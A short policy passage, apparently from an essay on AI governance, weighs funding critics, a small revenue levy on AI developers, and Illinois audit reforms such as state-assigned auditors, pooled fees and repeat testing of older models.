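Reserving money for critics can wait until someone has measured the selection it is meant to offset, because the right amount depends on that measurement. It could also split the field into two camps that each distrust the other's grants. A levy on developers would be worth the political difficulty if they refused to fund anything they did not control. The levy need not be large. At 0.1% of revenue, a company just above the Illinois threshold would pay about $500,000 a year, roughly the size of one Alignment Project grant, and the largest developers would pay far more.

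The case for acting early is stronger for audits, because a law will soon require them and developers clearly want to pass. State assignment and pooled fees would cost developers little more than the audits they must buy anyway. Repeat testing would cost more, and developers would have to keep old models available for it. Illinois has until January 2028 to make these changes, which will be easier before developers and auditors get used to choosing each other.
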